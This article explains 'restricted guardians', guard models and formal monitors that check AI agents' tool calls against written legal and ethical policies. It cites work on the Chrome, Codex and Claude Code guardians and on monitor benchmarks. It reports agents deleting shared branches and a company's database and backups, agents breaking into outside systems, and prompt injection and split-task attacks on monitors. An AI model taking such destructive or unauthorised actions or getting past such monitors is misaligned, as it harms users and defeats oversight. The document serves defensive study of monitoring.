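# Restricted AI guardians: narrow AI systems that monitor other AI systems or people for legal and ethical compliance

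## What a restricted guardian is and why it was proposed

A restricted guardian is an AI system whose only job is to check whether another AI system, or a person, follows given laws, policies or ethical norms. It reads a record of what the system or person has done or is about to do, compares it with written rules, and returns a verdict. It may also act on the verdict within limits its owners set, for instance by blocking a payment or alerting staff. The idea in this form dates from 2016, when the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, proposed "AI Guardians". Ten years later, *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, by the consultancy Gartner, recommends such systems under the trade name "guardian agents" to companies that have more AI running than their staff can oversee.

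### The vocabulary in one example

An incident that the AI company Anthropic adapted from its internal log shows the parts of the arrangement. A user told a coding assistant to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a software project where a programmer can try changes without affecting the main version. Some branches are stored on the programmer's own machine and others on a server the team shares. The assistant listed the branches on the server, wrote a search pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three reasons for blocking the command: the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

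The assistant in this story is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Each action it asks to perform is a tool call, so the listing was one tool call and the deletion another. The trajectory is the full record of the task's requests, actions and results, in order. When a guardian is placed over the agent, the agent becomes the monitored system. The guardian receives some or all of the trajectory and judges the next tool call against a policy, the written list of rules the guardian has to enforce. One rule might forbid deleting shared work that the user has not named. Today the guardian is usually a guard model, a language model trained or instructed to return a verdict on compliance. When the guardian should not decide alone, it passes the case to a human, which is called escalation.

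Whether the deletion command breaks the rule depends on what the user asked for. The same command would have been allowed if the user had named six shared branches and asked for their removal. The guardian therefore has to read the command together with the request, and it can make two kinds of error. Blocking a deletion that the user asked for is a false positive, and allowing one that the user never authorised is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of permitted actions that the guardian wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of violations that it misses. A guardian that blocks 5 out of 1,000 permitted commands and misses 10 out of 50 forbidden ones has a false positive rate of 0.5% and a false negative rate of 20%. Engineers often quote recall, which is one minus the false negative rate, or 80% in this example. If a builder lowers the threshold, the level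 of suspicion at which the guardian steps in, the guardian catches more violations but also blocks more permitted actions.

The agent in the branch story need not have been hostile. Anthropic attributes such cases to overeagerness, meaning that the agent takes more initiative than the user intended. The same failure can do much more damage. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company in April 2026, tried to solve it, and ended up deleting the company's database and all its backups.

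### The Etzionis' proposal

The Etzionis were thinking more of driverless cars than of office software. Their article *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* appeared in 2016 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. A longer companion for lawyers, *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016), followed that autumn. Both divide AI programs into two classes. Operational programs do the work, such as steering a car, granting a loan or ranking search results. Oversight programs, the guardians, check whether the operational programs have strayed from the law or their programmers' guidelines, and correct them if they have. The idea comes from ordinary institutions, where workers have supervisors and schoolteachers have principals.

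The Etzionis gave three reasons for not leaving the checking to people. The first was that AI systems change after launch. An operational program keeps collecting data and revises its own internal guidelines accordingly, so testing and certifying a car once is not enough. Their recurring example is a driverless car that observes how often human drivers break the speed limit and begins to do the same. They argued that no human could follow such changes, let alone in real time.

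The systems are also opaque, and the Etzionis give three possible reasons, borrowed from Jenna Burrell, a scholar at Berkeley. A company or government may keep its algorithm secret, the public may lack the training to understand it, or the program may be so large or rely so heavily on machine learning that even its programmers cannot explain it. Only the third reason is much of an argument for an AI overseer in particular, since a court can order the algorithm disclosed and an expert witness can explain it to people without training.

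Their last reason was the autonomy of smart machines, which make many choices without asking anyone and may even act against the guidelines their programmers installed. They gave a modest example, automatic emergency brakes, which stop a car without human input. Drivers complained of false alarms and of brakes that forced the car straight ahead while they were trying to steer elsewhere.

The point about learning fits the agents of 2026 only loosely. A language model typically learns in training, not while working, though its maker may replace it within months and its behaviour varies with what it reads during a task. The points about opacity and autonomy still apply, and later writers have put more emphasis on speed. Kolt (2026), who examines AI agents through the law of agency (the rules for people who act on another's behalf), argues that monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents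 that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Passi and Singh (2026), drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a small mistake can cascade because an agent moves fast and can act across many systems at once. The Etzionis also argued from speed in a follow-up article, *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. If a child runs into the target area of an autonomous weapon, they wrote, only another AI system can move fast enough to stop the mission.

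### Types of guardian

The Etzionis expected many specialised guardians rather than a single general one. One kind, the interrogator, finds out why something happened. In their fullest example, a bank is sued because its lending program has refused a disproportionate number of African American applicants. The bank replies that it had forbidden the program to use race or any stand-in for race, such as a postal code. If the court finds discrimination, it must still decide whether it was intentional, because the law punishes deliberate offences more harshly. The interrogator would have to work out whether programmers told the software to use race or the software learned from the data that race was a convenient proxy for class, education and geography. An expert witness could not tell, because the program keeps no record of its steps and nobody can find the answer by inspecting it.

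An auditor reviews a system's decisions for faults that its users would not notice. It might check whether financial planning software steers customers towards investments in which the software's developers have a stake. Intensive care units use programs that help determine the best treatment, and a doctor who fears litigation may find it hard to go against a program's recommendation. The Etzionis expected hospitals to want audits of those decisions.

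A monitor works while the monitored system is running. In a driverless car, it continuously checks the speed limit and the distance to other vehicles, even when the car is empty. Of the Etzionis' types, this is the closest to the guardian that would have stopped the branch deletion.

An enforcer goes beyond reporting, and its proposers expected to need it only in rare situations. If hackers repeatedly broke into a military contractor's computers, for example, the enforcer would first warn the contractor to strengthen its defences. If the contractor ignored the warnings, the enforcer would alert the contractor's clients or suspend its security clearance.

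The ethics bot deals with choices that the law leaves to each individual, such as giving to charity or donating an organ. The other guardians handle values that communities enforce by coercion, such as bans on murder and theft. The bot analyses thousands of items about one person, from the public internet and the person's own computers, infers the person's moral preferences, and passes them to the machines the person owns. If someone's past behaviour suggests concern for the environment, the bot might tell a financial program to invest in green companies and donate to the Sierra Club every year. The bot fits poorly with the other guardians because it supplies instructions, while they check conduct against existing ones. It also treats what people do as evidence of what they think is right, although a person who has never given to charity may still believe that he ought to.

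Manufacturers and owners would deploy some of these guardians, and courts and police would deploy others. Etzioni and Etzioni also wanted legislatures to require guardians over government surveillance programs. They wanted oversight to stay light because operational systems need latitude to learn. Humans would keep final control through an off switch on every system, including the guardians, because Etzioni and Etzioni had no new answer to the question of who guards the guardians.

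No such guardian existed in 2016, and the Etzionis' magazine article was mainly a call for research. They suggested that researchers formalise laws and values, build sets of legal and ethical dilemmas labelled with the desired outcomes, and design systems that humans can safely interrupt. Most guardians now use a language model to apply a policy written in plain English to a case, which the Etzionis did not foresee.

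### The circuit breaker

According to the Etzionis, a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, only capable enough that the system cannot outwit or short-circuit it. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* compares a guardian to a household circuit breaker, which is far less sophisticated than the wiring and appliances around it but quite reliable, and which a person can trip in an emergency.

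If the comparison holds, a simple and well-understood program can keep a powerful one in check. One weakness in the comparison is that a breaker responds to a single physical quantity, the current, which the wiring does not disguise, while no meter can detect whether a user has authorised a deletion. Etzioni and Etzioni also wrote in their law article the same year that guardians will need to become smarter as operational programs improve, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to a simple breaker.

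Experience since then supports a narrower version of the claim, which is that judging an action can be easier than planning one. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a guardian for Google's browsing agent that has less context than the agent but "a simpler job", which is to approve or reject. A more capable guardian still does this job better. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report on a guardian for OpenAI's coding agent and found that more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and discerning what the user intended. When Anthropic examined dangerous commands that its own guardian had let through, it found that in most cases the guard model had correctly identified the danger but had taken something the user said as approval for more than the user had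 approved. A simple automatic check can detect a deletion, but it can't decide whether a user's request to "clean up" covers that deletion.

### Other ways to secure compliance

Developers also train the working system itself to follow the rules, and a guardian does not replace that training. But Trębacz and colleagues observe that training also optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. A separate guardian has no user task to complete, so it avoids that particular pressure. Keeping the decision in a separate model also lets engineers test and improve the approval policy without changing the agent.

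Human audit, in which people inspect the record or approve each step, is the oldest method. The Etzionis thought it would fail because people would not understand what they were auditing. Evidence from coding tools suggests that inattention is also a problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the guardian blocked 89% of the same commands. Among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests, the refusal rate was about 5%. Anthropic sells the product and so has an interest in these results. The testers also worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake, so careful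 engineers guarding their own code would probably do better. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The remaining alternative is fixed software rules, such as a list of commands that may always run, a list of forbidden web addresses, or a sandbox (a sealed-off area of the computer that the agent cannot leave without permission). These rules are predictable and need little computing power, and persuasive text can't change their result. But they don't adjust to what the user wanted. A rule against deleting anything on the shared server would have saved the branches in the example, but it would also have stopped every user who wanted old branches deleted.

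In practice, developers combine fixed rules with a guardian. The network policy in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* lets the company's coding agent reach expected destinations, keeps it from blocked ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The guardian reviews what the fixed rules leave undecided, which can be a small share of actions. Trębacz and colleagues present an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the guardian reviewed the other 720 and refused 7.

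Oren Etzioni now leans towards fixed limits too. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into outside systems. Etzioni then argued in *Murphy's Law of AI* that better alignment (training a system so that its aims match its makers' intentions) would not prevent the next break-in, and that developers should limit what an agent can access. That autumn, Etzioni debated the MIT professor Max Tegmark. They disagreed about whether one of the break-ins was due to rogue AI or human error, but agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need (Etzioni 2026, *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark*).

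### Five kinds of restriction

The same reasoning applies to the guardian, which is itself an AI system with access to sensitive records and some power to interfere. A restriction is a limit on the guardian, and there are five kinds:

- Task: the guardian judges compliance and does no other work.
- Information: it sees only what it needs for the judgement.
- Powers: it can take only a few set actions, such as allowing, blocking or escalating.
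- Capabilities: it has no more general ability than the job demands.
- Goals: it pursues nothing beyond a correct verdict, and has no stake in the outcome or in its own continuation.

Current products mostly rely on limits to task, information and powers, because a builder can impose these from outside, with ordinary software around the model. Parker's guardian sees only a description of the action that the browsing agent proposes and never the raw web page, so text on a malicious page cannot reach it directly. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review* may look up missing context, but only through checks that change nothing. Limits on capabilities and goals concern the model itself and are harder to impose and verify. The circuit breaker is an argument that limited capabilities can be enough. Etzioni and Etzioni assumed that guardians "have no motives or interests of their own" and therefore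 expected them to respect privacy better than human inspectors do. A builder today has to establish this about a guardian's goals.

### From proposal to ordinary practice

Guardians became ordinary software within about a year. Google announced its guardian for Chrome's browsing agent in December 2025. OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent Codex in April 2026, and keeps the reviewer's policy in a code folder named "guardian". Trębacz and colleagues report that by the end of that month, sessions under this reviewer made up most of the company's internal use of the Codex desktop app. Anthropic made its equivalent, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans from 14 August, and in late October announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. All three products put a guard model beside the person who used to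 click "approve", or in that person's place. In each, the guardian decides whether to allow an action before it happens, as the Etzionis' monitor was to do in the car. But the Etzionis wanted guardians chiefly to keep machines within the law, whereas these products enforce security policies and the user's wishes.

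## Writing rules the guardian can check

The guardians in Chrome, Codex and Claude Code apply policies that their makers wrote for them. Laws and ethical norms are harder for a guardian to apply, because legislators write laws for officials and judges, who can ask what happened and why. A guardian has only its policy and the trajectory, so someone has to restate the law as rules whose breach would be visible in the trajectory.

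### From legal text to checkable rule

Suppose a customer of an online shop reports a lost parcel, and the shop's support agent decides to e-mail the customer's file to the delivery company. The file contains a name, an e-mail address and an order number. In the European Union, this e-mail is covered by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies, among other things, to use personal data only for declared purposes and to use no more of it than necessary for those purposes.

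The drafter first decides whom the rule binds. The legal duty falls on the shop, since an AI agent is not a legal person, so the rule should cover every agent that acts for the shop. Mistakes at this step produce rules that nobody can satisfy. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turn parts of the EU AI Act into automatic checks, and they admit that an earlier version of their work misread the Act on this point. The developer of a general-purpose model must provide a summary of its training data, while a company that builds on the model has to document only the data it adds itself. Their corrected check looks for the developer's summary and does not require records the company never had.

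Next the drafter states the act and whether the rule forbids, permits or requires it. Bans are the easiest to check, because the guardian can compare each tool call with the ban. An agent breaks an obligation by failing to act, so "delete a customer's data on request" can be checked only once the drafter adds a deadline and specifies which entry in the record counts as the deletion. The policy also needs a default for actions that no rule mentions. Forbidding these actions by default will stop more legitimate work than permitting them, but it will also stop harmful acts that nobody foresaw.

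Most legal rules apply only under certain conditions. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) describe a shopping agent that handles customers' e-mail addresses. They treat customer support as a legitimate interest of the company, so the agent may use an address for support without asking, but it needs the customer's consent to use the same address for marketing.

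If there are exceptions, the drafter has to name who can authorise them and how. In Kahani and colleagues' system, only the application's own consent mechanism, such as an opt-in form, can create a record of consent. A customer who types "I already consented to marketing yesterday" doesn't create one, so the monitor blocks the marketing e-mail. Most of the misses by Anthropic's guardian came from reading too much approval into users' words, and this restriction guards against that error.

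The last part is the evidence. For the lost parcel, the record has to show the recipient, the kinds of data in the file, the purpose of the e-mail and any consent. If a rule depends on a fact missing from the record, such as whether the delivery company stores the data securely, the guardian cannot check it. The builder can add the fact or leave the rule to people. Kahani and colleagues leave out several of the organisation's GDPR duties, including reporting data breaches, because a monitor inside a single session cannot check them.

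Each rule also needs the date it takes effect, which can change. Paul and Nandy worked from 2 August 2026, when the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start. An amendment has since postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). A guardian still using the old date would flag companies for not meeting duties that do not apply yet.

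Here are two policies the shop might adopt. Policy A allows the e-mail to the delivery company and policy B forbids it.

| Part of the rule | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Every agent acting for the shop | Every agent acting for the shop |
| Act | Agents may e-mail customer data to delivery companies | Agents may not e-mail customer data outside the shop |
| Conditions | The company is on the approved list, the purpose is tracing an order, and the file holds only name, e-mail address and order number | None |
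| Exception | None | The customer has consented |
| Who can authorise it | Nobody | The customer, through the form on the shop's website |
| Evidence of a breach | An unlisted recipient, another purpose or any other kind of data | An outside recipient with no earlier consent on record |

### The speed-limit experiment

Writing a rule that a guardian can check takes many small decisions, even when the law is a single number. *Inside Baseball* (2026), which examines baseball's automated ball and strike calls as a case of machine rule enforcement, cites speed limits as a typical rule whose breach seems easy to establish, since a car is either over the limit or not.

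Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", presented at a Stanford conference in 2013. They asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point. They received speed readings from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, along with a realistic set of speed limits that the researchers had built by hand. Working alone, each student had two weeks to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets.

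The researchers told the first group to implement "the letter of the law" and the second to implement the law's intent, which Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) explains as tolerating minor infractions. They gave the third group a carefully written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and also explained it aloud.

All the programs processed the same hour-long commute. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that they issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Much of the programmers' choice was about what to count as one offence. A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket, so the law never had to define where one speeding offence ends and the next begins. The car's computer, however, produced a continuous stream of readings. A programmer could treat each reading as an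 offence, merge consecutive readings into one offence, or base the penalty on how long the speeding lasted.

The programmers also had to choose how much speeding to tolerate. Officers usually let drivers exceed the limit by 5 to 10 miles per hour, and some students found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would. Such leniency has a practical reason, because hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all but one said no, and she agreed on condition that she could write in an exception for herself.

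The experiment covered only one law and one commute, and the programmers had no legal training. Still, the spread comes from discretion, the freedom that officers and courts have to decide which breaches to pursue and how to treat them, and cannot come from bad data or a difficult statute. A written limit doesn't mention that freedom because everyone involved assumes it. Hartzog later told Ars Technica that automated enforcement requires the designer to predict the different circumstances, whereas an officer can respond to them afterwards. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, added that legislators wrote many laws with "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion", so enforcing them perfectly changes what they do. They proposed that anyone who automates one stage of enforcement should preserve human judgement at another.

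A guardian's policy therefore has to state the tolerance, how to count repeated breaches, and which excuses matter, or send those questions to a person. Someone with authority over the rule should make these decisions. Robohub reports that the researchers warned against handing the coding of law to outside contractors, because seemingly minor details changed the results so much. At the same session, the legal scholar Harry Surden observed that designers of tax software already make many judgements about tax law, which the US tax authority accepts more or less without question.

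A lawyer's review of the finished code helps less than one might hope. *Catala* (2021) describes a programming language for translating statutes into code. After giving lawyers a two-hour course, its designers asked whether they could certify that a piece of code did "exactly what the law says and nothing more". In the second round, seven said yes, but two of the seven found an error the designers had planted in the code. The designers considered this encouraging for such a short course, but an organization that relied on those approvals would have put the wrong rule in force five times out of seven. A better check is to run the rule on cases for which lawyers have already agreed on the correct outcome.

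### Vague rules and rules that collide

Many legal standards are harder to check than a speed limit because they use words like "appropriate" or "necessary" instead of a number. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who say that only prescriptive rules are easy to write as code and that a provision requiring judgement needs a human decision-maker.

Paul and Nandy go further and have the company put a number on the vague standard and record where the number came from. The AI Act requires "appropriate levels" of robustness, for example, which they translate into a minimum pass rate on a set of simulated attacks:

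required rate = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerated decline)

If a company's documents claim that its system resists 95% of attacks, the company tolerates a decline of 3 points, and published benchmarks suggest a floor of 90%, the system has to resist at least 92%. All the inputs go on file with their sources, so an assessor who thinks 3 points is too generous can object to it. On two commercial systems, these checks reproduced all 12 findings of a manual expert audit. On the larger job, the checks took 18 hours of work and the manual audit took 72. But both methods measured compliance with a particular reading of the Act, and Paul and Nandy expect reasonable disagreement about what the Act means until courts and official standards settle it.

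Policy A does the same with the GDPR's requirement to use no more data than necessary. It replaces "necessary" with a list of three kinds of data for tracing a parcel. A customer or regulator may dispute the list, but the guardian can apply it.

Drafters can also measure how much an ambiguity matters before they argue about it. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) takes Italy's electoral law as enacted, turns every admissible reading of its counting rules into a program, and runs them all on the complete data of the 2022 general election. A shop could apply two readings of its policy to last year's e-mails. A lawyer could then decide the specific cases where the verdicts differ, and if there are none, the drafters can leave the ambiguity for later.

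The guardian needs a written order of priority for rules that conflict. For example, a customer may ask a bank to erase her file when money-laundering law requires the bank to keep it. The GDPR has an exception for such legal obligations, but the basic erasure rule that Kahani and colleagues programmed omits it, so the bank would have to add it. When the law provides no answer, the policy can rank its sources, for instance statute above company policy and company policy above a user's request. If two rules of equal rank conflict, the guardian should escalate and meanwhile choose the action that is easier to undo, which usually means holding an e-mail for an hour rather than sending it.

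### Formal monitors

One way to apply the written rules is to use a formal monitor, an ordinary program that compares recorded events with rules written in logic. Kahani and colleagues built one, called C-Trace, for four GDPR principles: consent, use only for declared purposes, use of only necessary data, and erasure on request.

C-Trace sits between the agent and its tools. It records each step as an event of a fixed type, such as a user message, a tool call, a consent or an erasure. It then labels the event with the kinds of data it carries and the purposes it serves, and checks it against earlier events. Under the consent rule, if an event uses personal data for a purpose that needs consent, an earlier event must be a consent to that purpose. Under the erasure rule, once a person's data has been erased, no later event may disclose that person's identity. The monitor allows the event, removes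 data the purpose does not need, or blocks the event, and logs the verdict. The check takes a few millionths of a second.

Kahani and colleagues tested the monitor on agents for a shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the researchers set them never to refuse a request, so that an agent's own refusals would not count as the monitor's successes. They ran each agent through 400 dialogues designed to provoke a violation and 100 legitimate ones. Without a monitor, the shopping agent broke the consent rule in every dialogue meant to provoke this. Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that finds personal data in single messages, still let 98% of those violations through, because a marketing e-mail doesn't show whether the customer agreed earlier to receive it. A cruder filter that blocked any tool call containing sensitive data stopped at least 98%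 of the legitimate requests to the bank's agent, which needs dates of birth and identity numbers to open accounts.

With correct labels, C-Trace let no violation through and blocked no legitimate request. This mainly confirms that the program works as designed, because with correct labels the monitor catches every breach of the written rules by construction. When the researchers removed 10% of the data labels at random, the monitor missed up to 12% of the violations of a given rule. With half the labels missing, it missed 60% of the violations of one rule. When they added false labels at a 10% rate, it blocked up to 16% of legitimate dialogues. The labels came from a simple pattern matcher, and a labeler in real use could fail in ways that random deletion does not imitate.

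The rule on declared purposes held up throughout because C-Trace takes the purpose mainly from a table linking each tool to its permitted use, which the researchers did not disturb. Drafters can likewise base rules on facts that ordinary software already records, such as the tool, the recipient and the entries in a consent register, so that checking them does not depend on how anyone interprets free text.

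The guarantee also covers only one interpretation of the GDPR, so a monitor can apply its consent rule without error and still enforce something that a court would reject. As a cross-check, the researchers gave a language model the text of the regulation and asked it to judge a sample of the violations. Its answers matched their test 88% of the time overall but only 71% of the time on consent. They attribute the gap to ambiguity about when a repurposed support channel needs consent.

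### Language models that read the law

The alternative is to give a guard model the legal text, or a policy based on it, and ask for a verdict. This avoids most of the translation into logic, and the model can read an attachment or a customer's complaint directly. But the builder loses any guarantee about how the model will interpret the rule.

In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) measured how well models apply the EU AI Act and the GDPR. They split each law into its clauses and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, write one permitted and one prohibited case for each. Guessing would score 50%. A small model that they trained for the task reached 66.9% on the AI Act and 77.3% on the GDPR, and all the general models without this training did worse. Llama Guard 3, a well-known guard model built to detect harmful content such as hate speech and dangerous instructions, scored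 48% on both laws, so a filter of this kind is evidently no substitute for a legal guardian.

The absolute scores deserve less trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the cases, but when it later judged them, it matched the intended answers only 59% of the time on the AI Act and 64% on the GDPR. Either it could not apply the law correctly, or many cases did not clearly have the answer it had assigned them. Three doctoral students rated a sample of the cases highly for fit with the law, but no court or practising lawyer decided the correct answers. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and far stronger ones are available now.

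*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) uses a debate between models to check whether a text breaks a written policy. The system splits the policy documents into passages and retrieves those most similar to the text under review. One model argues that the text breaks the policy and another defends it, usually for two rounds, and both have to rely on the retrieved passages. A third model, the judge, scores the policy breach and the practical danger from 1 to 3 each, then adds the scores. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 is borderline, and anything lower is safe.

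The main advantage is that the owner can change the rules by changing the documents. When Suleymanov and colleagues replaced a safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism, CourtGuard classified 90% of 100 edits correctly without retraining. A single guard model designed to read policies also scored 90%, so the debate did not improve accuracy on this test, but it did produce arguments a reviewer can read. A legal expert agreed with CourtGuard on 31 of 33 privacy and copyright cases under European law (93.9%). However, the expert was reviewing CourtGuard's verdicts and reasoning, and people who see a plausible argument first tend to agree with it more often than people who decide on their own. Verdicts from several lawyers who had not seen CourtGuard's output would be stronger evidence.

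Two features of the design would need to change in a legal guardian. The judge adds a danger score to a breach score, so a clear violation that harms nobody gets 3 + 1 = 4 and counts as borderline, even though the law may forbid it outright. Retrieval by similarity is also risky, because a legal exception is often many pages from the ban it modifies and may use different words. If the system retrieves the ban without the exception, both sides will debate the wrong rule. For a policy of a few pages, giving the model the whole text is safer.

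### One e-mail under two policies

In the lost-parcel case, the formal monitor receives a tool call with a recipient and an attachment, and labels the attachment as containing a name, an e-mail address and an order number. Under policy A, it confirms that the delivery company is on the approved list, the purpose is in the table and the file contains only the three permitted kinds of data, so it allows the e-mail. Under policy B, it identifies the recipient as external, searches the earlier events for consent, finds none and blocks the same e-mail.

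The guard model reads the policy and the trajectory as text. It should allow the e-mail under policy A, citing the clause on delivery companies, and block it under policy B. The guard model and the monitor should agree in a case this plain, and the monitor is cheaper to run and more predictable.

If the customer writes, "I agreed to all this when I signed up," the monitor ignores the sentence under policy B because only the website form can establish consent. A careful guard model would reach the same verdict because the policy names the form, but it would have to reject a reasonable-sounding claim every time, and some customers will phrase it more persuasively.

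A different change favours the guard model. Suppose the file includes a note that the customer is in hospital until Friday and wants the parcel brought to ward 6. The note reveals something about her health, which policy A does not allow the agent to share. A pattern matcher that looks for diagnoses and insurance numbers may well miss it, and the monitor would then approve the e-mail even though its logic was correct. A language model would probably recognise that the note reveals health information.

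The sensible design has the language model label the contents of the file and the formal monitor apply the rule to those labels and to the recorded facts, so that each does the part it does well. Kahani and colleagues recommend considering a block whenever the labels for high-risk data are uncertain. The language model can still make mistakes, but only about what the file contains, because it doesn't determine what counts as consent.

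### Ethical norms

The builder of a guardian knows who made a law and which courts can settle its meaning. An ethical norm often has no such authority behind it, so telling a guardian to "act ethically" leaves the choice of values to whoever trained the model. The policy should specify whose values apply.

A drafter can usefully start from Etzioni and Etzioni's division between norms enforced on everyone and choices left to the individual. Most norms in the first group are already law. A guardian can also enforce an organisation's ethical code on its own agents. For example, a hospital may promise more confidentiality than the law requires, and a shop may forbid its agents to pressure customers who have said no. Such a code binds because the organisation adopted it, and the drafter can break it into the same parts as a legal rule.

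A rule based on a personal choice should apply only to the person who stated it. If a customer tells her shopping agent never to buy leather, the guardian can hold that agent to her instruction until she withdraws it. It should not apply the rule to her neighbour's agent, or infer such a rule because a customer has never bought leather shoes.

Turning a moral idea into a measurable rule can also introduce a contested view. Paul and Nandy check an advisory chatbot for bias by sending it the same request while changing only a detail such as the customer's apparent age or income. They compare eight features of the answers, including how cautious the advice is and how strongly it recommends something. The chatbot fails if any feature differs significantly. But a 70-year-old saver may need more cautious advice than a 30-year-old, in which case the check would penalise good advice. The company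 has to decide which differences are unfair, because the statistical test only detects whether the answers differ. Suleymanov and colleagues similarly warn that a system which follows a broad or badly written policy to the letter may suppress legitimate discussion.

Some questions divide reasonable people even when the facts are clear. For example, the shop's agent might notice an elderly customer ordering the same expensive goods every week for a new acquaintance, and propose to alert her daughter. One person would call this a kindness and another a betrayal of the customer's privacy. The guardian can still check whether the shop has any lawful ground for telling the daughter. If the law forbids the message, the guardian blocks it. If the law leaves the choice open and the shop's code does not address it, the guardian should hold the message and pass the case to a named person, with the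 arguments on both sides.

No default is neutral. Holding the message is itself a moral choice, because the customer may lose her savings while the case waits. The policy should therefore state the default, who chose it and how quickly a person must answer. Guardians also cannot escalate every moral doubt without overwhelming the people who answer them. It seems reasonable to reserve escalation for actions that could seriously harm someone or that nobody can reverse, and to let the agent proceed with the rest, such as a joke to a customer that might be in poor taste.

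## Choosing what the guardian sees and what it may do

A written policy settles what counts as a breach. The builder still has to decide when the guardian applies the policy, how much of the record it reads, and what happens after the verdict. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeJudge*, express the guardian's task as a formula, which in plain words is:

verdict = guardian(policy, view(record so far, proposed action))

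The view is what the guardian gets to read from the record. It can be the entire record or little more than the user's request. Caldwell and colleagues study AI agents that probe clients' computer systems for security holes. The same command may be routine against one machine and a crime against another, and often only the user's request shows which machines the agent is allowed to probe.

### Before or after the action

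The formula describes a check before the action. The software around the agent holds each tool call, sends it to the guardian, and runs it only if the guardian accepts it. A guardian can also read the trajectory after the task has finished, but by then it can't prevent any of the actions. In the lost-parcel case the shop needs the earlier check, because it can't take back a customer's file once the delivery company has opened it.

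If the guardian checks actions before they run, each reviewed action has to wait for a verdict. The verdicts also cost money. In tests that Caldwell and colleagues ran in June 2026, 1,000 verdicts cost between about 50 cents and 18 dollars, depending on the guard model and what it could see.

Some breaches appear only in a longer record of an agent's actions. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives the example of an agent that fails to revoke temporary access. If the shop's agent opens a temporary login for the delivery company and never closes it, no single tool call breaks a rule. The guardian has to check whether the login is still open at the deadline or when the task ends.

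Reviewing actions after they happen also suits investigations. OpenAI (2026) describes an AI triage agent that starts when security software flags unusual behaviour by Codex. The agent reads the user's original request, the tool calls and their results, and the earlier approval decisions. It then sends an analysis to the security team, which decides whether the event was normal behaviour, an honest mistake or something serious.

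A builder doesn't necessarily need separate models to review finished work and to check actions before they happen. The guard model in *StepGuard* (2026) accepts either a completed trajectory or the record so far with a candidate action.

### One action or the whole trajectory

A guardian that checks before each action can still read the earlier steps. *AgentDoG2* argues that inspecting isolated actions is not enough in long tasks, where harm can build up from steps that each look harmless. It describes guard models trained separately for single steps and for full trajectories.

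*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared the options on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into innocuous requests. In others, the agent reads a tool result, such as an e-mail, in which an outsider has planted an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. Each monitor scored suspicion from 1 to 10 as the transcript unfolded, and could flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. The researchers counted a flag as timely if it fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that completed the attack.

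These are the results for one guard model, Gemma 4, with each column at its most favourable threshold:

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split tasks caught | Split tasks flagged in time | Injections caught | Injections flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Full record so far | The requests taken together | 96% | 17% | Over the 10% limit | Over the 10% limit |
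| Full record so far | The agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes selected from the record | The quotes | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

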